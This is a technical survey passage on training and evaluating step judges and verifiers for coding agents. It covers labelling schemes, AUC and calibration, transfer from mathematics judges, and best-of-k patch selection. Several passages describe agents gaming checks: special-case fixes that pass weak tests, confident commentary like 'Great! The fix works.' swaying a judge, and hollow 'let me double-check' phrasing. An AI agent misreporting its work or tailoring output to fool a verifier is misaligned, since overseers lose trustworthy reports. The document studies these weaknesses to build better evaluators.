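The judge receives only the lines up to the altered one. Each label requires one run of the tests, because the rest of the program already exists. Ye and colleagues obtained 8,401 labelled examples from 374 problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. Some programs passed all three tests even though the altered line contained an error, so Ye and colleagues had language models write more tests. Dai and colleagues trained on different problems, whose tests may have been better, but their assumption needs checking for each dataset.

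Another limitation is that the label depends on how well a line fits the rest of one particular solution, and better tests would not change that. Suppose the reference repair of the scheduling library keeps the helper's pair of numbers and adds the days to the hours. A rewritten line that returns days, hours and minutes would crash the callers and get a negative label, even though it is a good line for an agent that goes on to update the callers, as in turns 5 and 6.

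### Passing the final result back through the attempt

The OpenHands Critic, which Wang (2025) describes in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, needs no extra runs at all. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent. When it finishes an attempt, the last turn gets a label r_T of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The labels for earlier turns follow from

r_t = γ r_{t+1}, with γ = 0.99,

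so that r_t = 0.99^(T−t) r_T. The six turns of the bug fix would get 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. The special case at turn 4 therefore gets a slightly higher label than the discovery of the faulty helper at turn 3. In a failed attempt every label is 0.

The rule makes more sense over thousands of attempts. Each attempt is one continuation from each of its prefixes, so apart from the discount, each label is an unbiased single-sample estimate of the step's value. If most attempts that add special cases fail, the judge can learn to score such steps low. But all the labels in an attempt depend on the same final result, so labels from 60 turns of one attempt provide much less information than 60 separate restarts.

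Wang calls this temporal-difference learning. The term normally means building the target for one step partly from the judge's own estimates for later steps, as Xi and colleagues do. If their judge gives turn 5 a high score, the target for turn 4 goes up too, even if the agent later fails for an unrelated reason. The targets therefore depend less on luck at the end of the attempt. Early in training, however, the judge's estimates are inaccurate, and the targets spread these errors to other steps.

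### Comparing steps with a known patch

An engineer can also use a known fix to assess an agent's own steps. Training tasks built from real bugs usually include the fix that developers wrote. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) presents P2T, a method in which one model works backwards from that fix to list the facts and milestones an agent would have to establish before the fix made sense. The model then links these items in a dependency graph. A second model reads the prefix and marks which items the agent has established so far.

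Let U_t be the items established after turn t, and A_{t−1} the items that were available before the turn, meaning that the agent had established everything they depend on. The progress made at turn t is

Prog_t = |U_t \ U_{t−1}| / max(|A_{t−1}|, 1),

or 0 if the turn establishes anything that was not yet available. The top of the fraction counts the newly established items. Suppose that after turn 2 of the bug fix two items are available, that the parser recognises the letter "d" and that the helper drops the days. Turn 3 establishes the second one and scores 0.5. An agent that rewrote the helper at turn 3 without tracing the fault would score 0, even if its edit was correct. This is the credit for investigation that test counts could not give.

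P2T uses the scores to assemble good attempts for an agent to imitate. It does not train a judge, though the same scores could serve as labels for training one. The usual alternative is to keep whole attempts that pass the tests. With one of the two teacher models, 7.6% of the attempts kept this way had run into the 100-step limit, and 70.2% of the tasks contributed no attempts because the teacher never passed their tests. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on those attempts solved 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified. It solved 42.4% after training on the same number of P2T attempts, and 50.4% with the full P2T set, which includes tasks that the teacher could not solve by itself.

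A method with access to the answer can easily reward lucky guesses. P2T therefore checks that each step it rewrites mentions only files and functions that have already appeared in the attempt, and that earlier output supports the step's reasoning. Without this check, the result fell from 50.4% to 43.2%.

There is some evidence that the graph captures what an agent needs to know. Among attempts made without the graph, those that covered more of it succeeded more often, with a correlation of about 0.36. Giving the graph to a solver raised its success rate from around 30% to over 94%, but this is weaker evidence than the increase suggests because some of the graph's items describe the edits. The graph also comes from a single patch, so an agent working towards a different correct fix may not get credit.

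*SWE-MILE* (2026) uses simpler milestones. It gives credit for viewing relevant files and for the share of failing tests that now pass. But Yao and colleagues found that how many of the known patch's files an agent had opened was only a weak predictor of success, and had no predictive value before about turn 20.

### Prompting a model to judge

An engineer can also skip the labels and ask an existing model to score the steps, often with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria. If c_i is 1 when the prefix meets criterion i and 0 when it does not, and w_i is the weight of that criterion, the score is

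Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i.

Suppose a rubric gives two points for reproducing the fault, three for tracing its cause and one for trying other inputs. After turn 4, the agent has reproduced the fault and traced its cause, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83, even though it has just added the special case and its step value is only 0.50.

Judges often give high scores to doubtful work. *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, from the cloud company Nebius, found that an untrained judge was too optimistic. The paper's explanation is that agents' attempts generally look plausible and the prompt did not list all the ways they could fail. Yao and colleagues found that rubric scores rose with the length of the attempt and became less accurate as they rose. A rubric that mostly rewards activities would behave this way, because a longer attempt has more time to complete them.

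Rubrics can still pick up real faults. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 model check attempts for 24 features. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as looping on a failed action, and most of the rest concern how the user responds afterwards. On two benchmarks, success rates were 15 to 21 percentage points lower when o3 noted an incomplete implementation or insufficient testing, debugging or analysis. Wang and colleagues then trained a smaller judge to predict both these features and the outcome.

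### What a judge inherits from the tests

Apart from rubrics, all of these sources depend on tests at some stage. P2T scores steps without running tests but discards any attempt whose final patch fails them. Many trajectory judges also depend on tests. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging without execution, partly because the tests in real repositories are often too specific or unrelated to the issue, but it labels its training attempts by whether they pass such tests. Most trained judges for code therefore learn to predict test results.

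How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose an attempt has a probability V of ending in a correct patch, and the tests pass a share s of correct patches and a share w of wrong ones. A judge that learns the test results perfectly will give it the score

V′ = sV + w(1 − V) = w + (s − w)V.

With s = 0.95 and w = 0.10, true values of 0, 0.5 and 1 become 0.10, 0.525 and 0.95. The scores shift slightly but keep the same order. So if test errors were random, they would do little harm to a judge that only has to rank attempts.

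The errors found in audits are systematic. Weak tests pass incomplete fixes, and over-strict tests reject repairs that use different names. A judge trained on many such results can learn to prefer special-case fixes to general repairs, and more labels of the same kind would reinforce that preference.

### What a judge can add to its labels

A judge that only predicts test results is still useful because reference tests apply to one task, and a user with a new bug has none. A judge trained on thousands of tasks can recognise patterns that tend to precede failure in a project it has never seen. It can also be less affected by the quirks of a single test suite, as long as other suites do not share them.

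Training a judge takes a lot of data. Shum and colleagues used their judge to pick one of several finished attempts. When they trained it on fewer than 5,000 examples, its choices sometimes got worse as the number of candidates increased, because each extra candidate was another chance for the judge to score a wrong attempt too highly. Judges trained on more than 20,000 examples generally made better choices with more candidates.

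A judge can also score states that tests cannot assess, such as turn 3 in the scheduling example, which changes no code, and turn 5, which leaves the program crashing. The labels for these prefixes come from what happened later, so the judge can learn that a crash after a sensible rewrite is often a good sign.

A trained judge can also save time, but how much depends on what it replaces. Wang and colleagues' judge filled in the rubric for one piece of work in 1.1 seconds, while o3 took 17. A judge saves little time over execution in a project whose tests finish in a second or two. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to assess new unit tests without running them. The model reads the code and predicts whether a test will run, whether it will cover more lines, and whether it will catch more deliberately planted bugs. Its average F1 score, which combines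 precision and recall, was 0.69. That may be good enough to sort a large batch of tests before running the promising ones.

### Can the judge find the first wrong step?

Before using a judge, an engineer should test it on tasks not used in its training. One test is whether it can locate the first mistake in a program. For programs written line by line, Dai and colleagues' search can supply the correct locations. In their five-line example, the failure point is line 4. If the engineer treats any score below 0.5 as a sign of error, a judge that scores the five prefixes 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 locates the mistake correctly. A score of 0.4 for the third prefix would have wrongly placed the mistake on line 3. The judge's accuracy is the share of programs for which it locates the right line.

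The check should include correct programs and report accuracy on them separately. Otherwise, a judge that marks every program as wrong can appear accurate. Checking a judge for a coding agent also requires a definition of a wrong step, because the agent can correct a mistake later. In the bug fix, a person would probably mark turn 4, where the agent adds the special case, while a judge that relied on test counts would mark turn 5.

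### Does it rank successes above failures?

The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A judge that guesses gets 0.5. Suppose three successful attempts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The success scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

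If AUC is computed over pairs of attempts pooled from many tasks, a judge can score well by recognising easy tasks, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task. One of Wang and colleagues' judges had an AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench attempts. But on tasks where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed, it picked a successful one only 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Pooling across tasks is a likely reason for the mismatch.

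Prefix length can mislead in the same way, because late prefixes often look better than early ones. Yao and colleagues designed their judge to compare prefixes of equal length, and they warn against comparing its scores between early and late points in an attempt. The AUC for such a judge should use pairs of prefixes from the same task and turn.

Even a perfect judge can have a low AUC. Suppose half the prefixes have a step value of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, and the judge assigns every prefix its true value. Some of the 0.8 prefixes still fail and some of the 0.4 prefixes still succeed, so the judge's AUC is only 0.71. A low AUC early in an attempt may mean that the outcome is still open.

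### Do the scores match the success rates?

The *calibration error* (ECE) measures how accurate the scores are as probabilities. The engineer sorts N prefixes into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width, and calculates

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − success rate in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of prefixes in bin b. Suppose a judge gives 60 prefixes a score of 0.9, and 42 of them succeed, a rate of 0.7. It gives another 40 a score of 0.2, and 8 succeed, which matches the score. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

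A low ECE does not show that a judge can tell which prefixes will succeed. In the same example, half of the 100 prefixes succeed, so a judge that gave every one of them 0.5 would have an ECE of 0 but an AUC of 0.5, making it perfectly calibrated and useless for choosing between them. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter agent that played ALFWorld and learned to state its confidence. The agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while its success rate was 0.057. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. AUC early in the attempt also rose by between 0.048 and 0.101, which shows that the agent had learned something about individual steps.

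Good ranking does not guarantee good calibration either. When Shum and colleagues trained their judge on two successes for every failure, it had an AUC of 0.805 and an ECE of 0.080 on attempts by one agent. With one success for every eight failures, the AUC fell only to 0.778, but the ECE rose to 0.349. They also compared two early judges that improved results by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to select among finished attempts. The judges' AUCs differed by 0.095, and one had three times the calibration error of the other.

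Overestimates can do more harm than underestimates if a high score lets a bad attempt continue. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) therefore reports two measures of squared error. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the judge's score and the success rate of sampled continuations. The *positive Brier score* counts the gap only when the judge's score is too high.

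### Why the true value stays out of reach

These comparisons use estimated success rates, because no finite number of continuations reveals a prefix's exact step value. If the true value is 0.5 and the engineer runs eight continuations, a judge that correctly answers 0.5 will appear wrong by 0.14 on average. An engineer who ranked judges by their errors on a few dozen prefixes could easily pick the wrong one.

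Calibration error is affected less because it averages over all the prefixes in a bin. Measuring it doesn't require restarts, since the engineer can take one prefix from each of many finished attempts and use the attempt's own result. With 200 such prefixes in a bin, the standard error of the success rate is at most about 0.035. Taking 200 prefixes from only a few attempts would give a much less precise estimate, because prefixes from the same attempt share one result.

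More data cannot correct for bad tests, and a judge that has learned their faults will score well when it is evaluated with the same tests. Wang and colleagues instead compared judges by what users did with the agent's code. A judge trained only on benchmark test results had an AUC of 0.48 for predicting whether users merged the work and 0.45 for whether the code survived into the final version, no better than guessing. To measure how well a judge predicts correctness, an engineer can have people review a sample of attempts, including some that passed the tests, and calculate the judge's AUC from their verdicts.

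## Using a judge trained on mathematics or on another agent

Labelling enough coding attempts to train a step judge is expensive. Reusing a published judge trained on mathematics or on other agents' attempts would save most of that cost. The evidence that this works is fairly good for choosing among short programs but poor for judging an agent's actions.

### From mathematics to short programs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, trained two judges from the same 72-billion-parameter model, one on step labels for mathematical solutions, including those Lightman and colleagues had collected, and the other on step labels for solutions to programming problems. Three other models then wrote programs for four coding benchmarks, and each judge picked one of eight programs for each problem (one of four when QwQ wrote them). The table gives the percentage of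 problems solved, averaged over the four benchmarks.

| Model writing the programs | One program | Majority vote | Mathematics judge | Code judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The mathematics judge did better in eight of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, tied in two and did worse in two. The gaps are small. On HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, they range from three to six programs.

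This doesn't show that mathematics labels are as good as code labels for judging code. The mathematics labels came from people and from restarts, and Chen and colleagues kept only the steps where several models gave the same location for the error. A language model generated the code labels, so the code judge may have had worse data. Both judges also started from a large general model that had already been trained on plenty of code.

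The programs were short and self-contained, and the judges read them together with the reasoning behind them, much as they would read a mathematical solution. BigCodeBench is probably the benchmark furthest from this format, because its tasks use outside libraries. Neither judge helped there. Using one QwQ program per problem solved 54.3% of the problems, compared with 54.2% with the mathematics judge and 53.1% with the code judge.

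Chen and colleagues also examined what leads the mathematics judge to score a response highly. They measured how much each weight of a reference model contributed to processing a response, then compared the resulting patterns for mathematics and coding responses. The similarity was 26.75 for unselected responses and 30.95 for responses the judges had picked. In one example, a response in which the model went back over its own work got higher scores. They conclude that the judge gives higher scores to similar patterns of reasoning in both subjects.

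That is plausible, but the judge also picks more correct responses, and these may resemble each other more than incorrect ones do. Comparing its picks with randomly chosen correct responses would help separate the two explanations. If the judge responds to the style of careful reasoning, a coding agent could mislead it by writing "let me double-check this" without checking anything.

Smaller judges have had less success with code. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared two judges built from the same base model. ThinkPRM, their own judge, writes out a check of every step before giving its verdict. They trained it on 1,000 written checks whose verdicts matched the human labels, with about 8,000 step labels in total. The other judge outputs a score directly and was trained on all 712,000 labels in the training set. Both sets of training data contained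 only mathematics. On 200 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, ThinkPRM's selections were 4.5 percentage points better than the other judge's, a difference of about nine problems. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics judge from Zhang and colleagues also did poorly on these problems.

A judge that reasons in writing can use the base model's knowledge of code, which may be why it performed better when the subject changed. But Khalifa and colleagues found two faults in ThinkPRM that would matter more with an agent. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, so they are poor estimates of probability. Once it has marked one step as wrong, it also becomes more likely to mark the following steps as wrong.

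The distance between subjects also matters. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on logic puzzles and tested it on mathematics. They took chains of deductions that a symbolic prover had verified, inserted an error at a chosen step and recomputed everything after it. The prover also checked that the false conclusion didn't follow from the earlier steps. This method gives exact labels for the first error with little effort.

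On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors in mathematical solutions, the model's average F1 score rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with 20,000. Some of the training carries over to mathematics, and more data helps, but exact labels in one subject don't make up for a lack of training in another. Zhang and colleagues' success-trained judge, the weaker of their two at finding errors, scored 40.1 on the same benchmark, though it used a different base model.

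### What changes when the steps are actions

A judge can check each claim in a mathematical solution against the claims before it, but whether an agent's action is good depends on the state of the project and the rules of the tool. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to copy some files into a backup directory. One candidate action passes the file paths to `cp`. That would work in an ordinary shell, but this environment's `cp` only handles files and folders in the current directory, so the correct action is to change directory first. A judge that knows only the usual `cp` would approve the wrong action, and more training on mathematics would not correct this.

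The record also includes tool outputs. The agent can misread them, ignore them or claim that they confirm something they don't. To catch these errors, a judge has to compare what the agent wrote with what the tool returned. A written mathematical solution contains no tool outputs to compare the text with.

An agent also has to explore, because at the start it doesn't know what is in the project. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses three labels. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. A search that finds the duration code in the scheduling library would get +1, and a sensible search that finds nothing would get 0.

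They also needed a rule for mistakes that the agent later repairs. After an error, every step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves to an unrelated part of the task, and the correction itself gets +1. In the scheduling example, the special case at turn 4 would get −1, and its removal at turn 5 would get +1. If a judge had learned from mathematics that no step after the first error can be right, it would mark turns 4, 5 and 6 as wrong. ThinkPRM's tendency to extend its first negative verdict to later steps makes the same mistake more likely.

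Fan and colleagues emphasise the opposite danger, that an agent's mistakes often can't be undone, as when it sends an email to the wrong person or deletes a file. Coding agents can make both reversible and irreversible mistakes. An agent can easily reverse an edit to a file under version control, but it may not be able to recover a production database that it has wiped. A judge for agents has to tell these mistakes apart, and it can't learn to do so from training on mathematics.

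### How step judges score on tool-using agents

Li and colleagues' benchmark has 984 cases. Each contains the history of an attempt, a description of the tools, and two possible next actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. The judge has to pick the correct action, and random guessing would score 50%. Three judges trained on mathematics averaged between 50.8% and 52.8%, and one trained on web browsing averaged 49.2%. General models did far better without special training, with GPT-5 scoring 74.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scoring 75.1%.

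Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on tool use with reinforcement learning, and it had the highest average, 78.6%. Its lead over Claude is less impressive because it comes entirely from the two subsets that supplied the judge's training data. On one of them, BFCL, the trained judge scored 86.4%, while GPT-5 scored 44.1% and Claude 45.9%. When strong models score below chance on a two-way choice, they have probably missed some local rule, like the one about `cp`, or the labels are wrong.

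The other two subsets, GTA and ToolTalk, are a better test of reuse because the trained judges had seen neither. The results show that a specialised judge can be worse on unfamiliar tools than the model it was built from. Averaged over the two subsets, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 64.9%. Training it to imitate the correct choices reduced this to 51.6%, or 56.0% when it also learned to write out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised it to 79.0%, still well short of Claude's 92.3%.

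A bad judge can also be worse than no judge. When Li and colleagues used judges to guide a search among eight candidates, judges that were less than 50% accurate on the benchmark often made the results worse.

Fan and colleagues' benchmark tests the harder task of labelling every step. It has 1,000 attempts at 200 tasks, with 8,509 labelled steps. Two people labelled each step independently and agreed 89.1% of the time. They saw suggested labels from three language models, which could have inflated their agreement, but a separate group working without the suggestions agreed with the final labels on 84.1% of the steps in a sample.

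Fan and colleagues tested 20 models, none of which was a specialised step judge. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but got the first error right in only 65.8% of the attempts. Chi and Wang found a similar gap on their logic puzzles, where GPT-5 classified 86.6% of the steps correctly and located the first error in 57.5% of the chains. First-error accuracy is usually lower than step accuracy, and it is the more relevant measure for a developer who wants to stop an agent at its first serious mistake.

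Fan and colleagues examined the errors of two models most closely. Both called too many steps correct and often mistook neutral steps for useful ones. This is partly excusable, because it may take several turns to see whether a search was useful. Averaging step labels into a score for the whole attempt creates another problem. The weakest agent in the benchmark had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up on hard tasks before making many mistakes. A judge that rewarded the share of correct steps would therefore favour giving up early.

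Training on the right kind of data does help. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of the labelled attempts, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. But the tasks in both benchmarks involve looking things up, calling functions and serving customers rather than repairing software projects, so they are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

### From one coding agent to another

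A judge trained on coding attempts does not have to transfer from mathematics to code, but those attempts may have come from a different agent than the one it judges. The OpenHands Critic learned from test results passed back through each coding attempt. Yao and colleagues tried it on SWE-bench Verified with two models it had not been trained on, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The *scaffold*, the program that runs the model's tool calls, also differed from the one used in training. Each model made eight attempts per task. The critic read the first 20, 40, 60 or 80 turns of each attempt and picked one attempt. The table gives the percentage of the 500 tasks on which the chosen attempt succeeded.

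| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| Critic, first 20 turns | 57.8 | 64.2 |
| Critic, first 40 turns | 58.4 | 64.0 |
| Critic, first 60 turns | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Critic, first 80 turns | 59.6 | 64.6 |
| With perfect knowledge | 76.2 | 78.6 |

The critic's best result is 1.8 points (nine tasks) above chance. Five of its eight results are below chance, two on Nemotron and three on Qwen. Yao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so the small gains may be noise.

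A shortage of evidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Yao and colleagues' own method, Contextual Early Reward (CER), beat random choice on both models with a budget of only 20 turns. CER writes new scoring criteria for each group of prefixes.

Yao and colleagues suspect a similar problem with SWE-RM, Shum and colleagues' judge of finished attempts, which learned mainly from a Qwen coding model. SWE-RM scored 6.0 points below CER's best result on Nemotron and 3.8 points below it on Qwen. But its gains over random choice were nearly equal, at 3.0 points on Nemotron and 3.1 on Qwen, so the evidence that it favours its own model family is weak.

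The value of a step depends on which agent continues the work, so changing the agent can reverse the ranking of two attempts. In the scheduling example, a competent agent has a 0.80 chance of success from turn 5, with the helper rewritten, and a 0.50 chance from turn 4, with the special case in place. A weak agent that rarely manages to update the callers might have a 0.20 chance from turn 5 and a 0.30 chance from turn 4. A judge trained on the competent agent would then pick the wrong attempt for the weak one. If the new agent's chances were lower by the same amount everywhere, the ranking would stay the same.

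CER also reuses lessons from an agent's past attempts. It keeps a written bank of lessons about which evidence a judge should reward or distrust, drawn from groups of attempts that the judge had ranked badly. Yao and colleagues swapped the banks of two agents, Nemotron and the stronger Qwen, on 100 tasks. Nemotron solved one or two more tasks with Qwen's lessons than with its own, while Qwen solved five to seven fewer with Nemotron's.

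A gain of one or two tasks in 100 could easily be luck. The loss is more convincing because it appeared at all four turn budgets, though all four used the same tasks. With only one pair of models tested, it is too early to conclude that lessons from stronger agents are generally safe to use. Between 51% and 60% of the lessons CER retrieved came from the same project as the task, so the results are weak evidence about projects the bank doesn't cover.

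### A cheap test before reuse

An engineer can test a borrowed judge on attempts that the new agent has already made. About 50 past tasks with reliable tests should be enough, as long as the agent has both succeeded and failed at each one. The engineer cuts each attempt at the turn where the judge will be used, has the judge score the prefixes, and calculates the AUC separately for each task. Yao and colleagues use almost the same measure to decide which lessons to keep, but they count ties as errors.

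If the AUC varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3, its average over 50 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04, so a judge that averages 0.60 is probably better than guessing. With 10 tasks the standard error is about 0.09, and the same average could easily be due to chance.

A general model given only a prompt and the tool descriptions is a useful baseline for scoring the same prefixes, since such a model beat every specialised judge on Li and colleagues' unfamiliar tools. The engineer can also check whether the judge's scores depend on tool outputs or just on the agent's tone, by replacing a passing test result with a crash in a few prefixes and leaving the agent's confident commentary unchanged. If the scores barely change, the judge is not fit for use with an agent, even if its average performance is good.

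A judge that passes this check can rank this agent's attempts, but its calibration needs a separate check. Both checks need repeating when the agent's model or scaffold changes.

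## Choosing among finished attempts

A coding agent rarely writes the same patch twice, so running it several times on one bug gives several chances at a correct fix. In *best-of-k selection*, the agent makes k separate attempts, a verifier scores each one, and the engineer keeps the highest-scoring one. The verifier can be a set of generated tests, a trajectory judge that reads each finished attempt without running the code, or both.

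Picking one of the attempts at random solves as many tasks, on average, as making only one. A perfect verifier would solve every task on which at least one attempt succeeded, which is the pass@k rate. Real verifiers usually fall in between, and one way to grade them is by the share of the gap that they close:

(success rate with the verifier − random) / (pass@k − random).

If random choice solves 40% of the tasks, pass@k is 60% and the verifier reaches 50%, the verifier has closed half the gap between random choice and pass@k. Raw success rates depend much more on the agent than this fraction does. On SWE-bench Verified, they also reflect the benchmark's faulty tests and any original fixes the agent's model has memorized. Two verifiers should therefore be compared on the same set of attempts.

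### Generated tests against a judge

Jain and colleagues made this comparison for R2E-Gym. Their 32-billion-parameter agent made 26 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of the tasks with a single attempt, and at least one of the 26 attempts succeeded on 64.4% of them (pass@26). Every attempt failed on the other 35.6%, so no verifier could have chosen a correct one.

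Their test-based verifier first runs the project's regression tests and gives a score of 0 to any patch that does worse on them than the best candidate. Each remaining patch gets one point for every generated test it passes. For the judge, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful, to answer YES or NO to the question of whether an attempt had succeeded. The judge's score is

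J = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)),

where P(YES) and P(NO) are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers.

Both verifiers soon levelled off as the number of attempts grew, the tests at 43.7% and the judge at 42.8%. Together they reached 51.0%. The tests closed about 31% of the gap, the judge 28% and the combination 55%.

The combination probably does so well because the two verifiers make different mistakes. Generated tests often give several patches the same score, since few of the tests distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. The judge's scores rarely tie, but it scores patches without testing whether they work.

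### The combined score

Jain and colleagues score attempt k as

combined_k = Top_n(J_k) + T_k.

J_k is the judge's score. Top_n leaves it unchanged if it is among the n highest and otherwise replaces it with −∞, which rules the attempt out. T_k, the test-based score, is the number of generated tests a patch passes, or 0 if another patch did better on the regression tests. In practice, regression results are compared only among the n attempts with the highest judge scores, so at least one of these keeps its test-based score.

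Suppose an agent has written four patches for a bug, all with the same regression results. There are ten generated tests, and n = 3.

| Patch | Judge score | Generated tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 7 | 7.91 |
| B | 0.62 | 9 | 9.62 |
| C | 0.55 | 9 | 9.55 |
| D | 0.10 | 10 | −∞ |

D ranks first on tests alone, A on the judge's score alone, and B on the combination. In the combination, the judge's score removes D and breaks the tie between B and C. A's higher judge score can't make up for passing two fewer tests than B, because each test counts as a whole point and the judge's score never exceeds 1. Anyone copying the formula should keep that scale. If the engineer entered the tests as a fraction passed, A would score 0.91 + 0.7 = 1.61 and beat B, which would score 0.62 + 0.9 = 1.52.

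B is a better choice than D only if B is correct and D is not. The test that B fails and D passes would then be toxic, because it fails a correct patch and passes an incorrect one, like the test in the scheduling example that expected a pair. B is a better choice than A only if A is incorrect despite its judge score of 0.91. A fails at least two tests that B passes, which suggests that it is incorrect. The choice between B and C rests on a difference of only 0.07 in the judge's scores, but either choice is fine if both patches are correct.

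So the rule works when the judge can identify bad patches, even if it can't reliably pick the best one, and when most of the tests give correct results for the patches that remain. If D were the only correct patch, the filter would have removed it. With n = 4, D would win with a score of 10.10.

*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a filter makes this mistake. A judge discarded half of the 16 attempts per task by DeepSWE-Preview, another 32-billion-parameter agent. On tasks with at least one correct patch, at least one survived 97.44% of the time. Discarding half at random kept one 93.19% of the time, because most tasks the agent could solve had several correct patches. The filter is therefore fairly safe for an agent that often succeeds, but riskier on hard tasks, where only one attempt in 16 may be correct.

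### Which parts of the combination matter

Jain and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the combined verifier. All the figures are for 26 attempts except the first.

| Method of selection | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4 |
| Judge only | 42.8 |
| Regression and generated tests, no judge | 43.7 |
| Judge and regression tests, no generated tests | 47.4 |
| Full combination, with tests from Agentless | 48.8 |
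| Full combination, without the top-n filter | 49.8 |
| Full combination | 51.0 |
| Perfect choice | 64.4 |

Adding the regression tests to the judge gains 4.6 points, and adding the generated tests as well gains another 3.6, for a total of 8.2 over the judge alone. The regression tests are the obvious first addition because no model has to write them. Generated tests from Jain and colleagues' testing agent gained 2.2 points more than those from Agentless, which writes tests without first exploring the project.

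The top-n filter adds 1.2 points, or six tasks. Jain and colleagues think it helps by keeping toxic tests away from bad patches. That fits the example of patch D, but six tasks out of 500 could also be luck.

They also found that more tests can be a better use of computation than more attempts. Going from 16 to 21 attempts raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3%. A run of the testing agent usually takes less computation than another attempt at the repair.

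Han and colleagues later repeated the combined selection with new attempts by the same R2E-Gym agent. With 16 attempts per task, they got 46.56%, compared with the 49.4% Jain and colleagues had reported for the same number. Han and colleagues generated only one set of tests per task, which may explain much of the difference. Replacing the judge with DeepSWE's raised the result on the same attempts to 49.70%. The original score was therefore about right, but Han and colleagues did not retest whether the combination beats each of its parts.

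Short attempts succeed more often, and another of their results suggests that a judge may have learned little more than that. In their version of the procedure, the judge discards half the attempts before the tests run, then picks the winner from those that pass. For the discarding stage, they tried replacing the judge with a rule that keeps the attempts with the fewest steps. The rule scored 47.60% on the R2E-Gym agent, slightly better than the original judge, and 58.39% on DeepSWE-Preview, slightly worse than the 59.26% scored with that agent's own judge.

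### Does the judge read the patch or the commentary?

An attempt includes the agent's comments on its own work as well as its patch, and an agent can sound confident even when it is wrong. To see which parts of the attempt their judge relied on, Jain and colleagues trained other judges on only some of those parts. A judge that saw only the final patch chose a correct one for 37.6% of the tasks, compared with 42.8% for the judge that saw the whole attempt. Jain and colleagues conclude that the judge relies heavily on features such as the agent's stated thoughts.

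The 5.2-point drop doesn't establish this by itself, because the rest of the attempt includes the agent's actions and the output of its commands. If the agent ran the project's tests and three failed, the judge should take that into account. A third judge, which saw everything except the agent's thoughts, reached 41.4%. Removing the thoughts therefore lowered the score by only 1.4 points, and most of the drop came from removing the actions and outputs.

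More direct evidence comes from an incorrect attempt at a SymPy task that the judge accepted. Jain and colleagues measured the judge's attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its input, when it answered YES. The two passages with the most attention were a list in which the agent claimed to have reproduced the issue and handled edge cases, and a message beginning "Great! The fix works." The example is worrying, although attention is only a rough guide to what caused an answer.

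*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by showing its verifiers only the task, the patch and any tests or criteria written for the task, with none of the agent's commentary. It compared several verifiers on SWE-bench Verified, using 16 attempts per task by Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Picking attempts at random solved 39.6% of tasks. Picking them with GPT-5, which judged each patch directly, solved 50.2%, and picking them with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 49.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts succeeded on 65.6% of tasks, so GPT-5 closed 41% of the gap between random and perfect selection, and the tests closed 36%.

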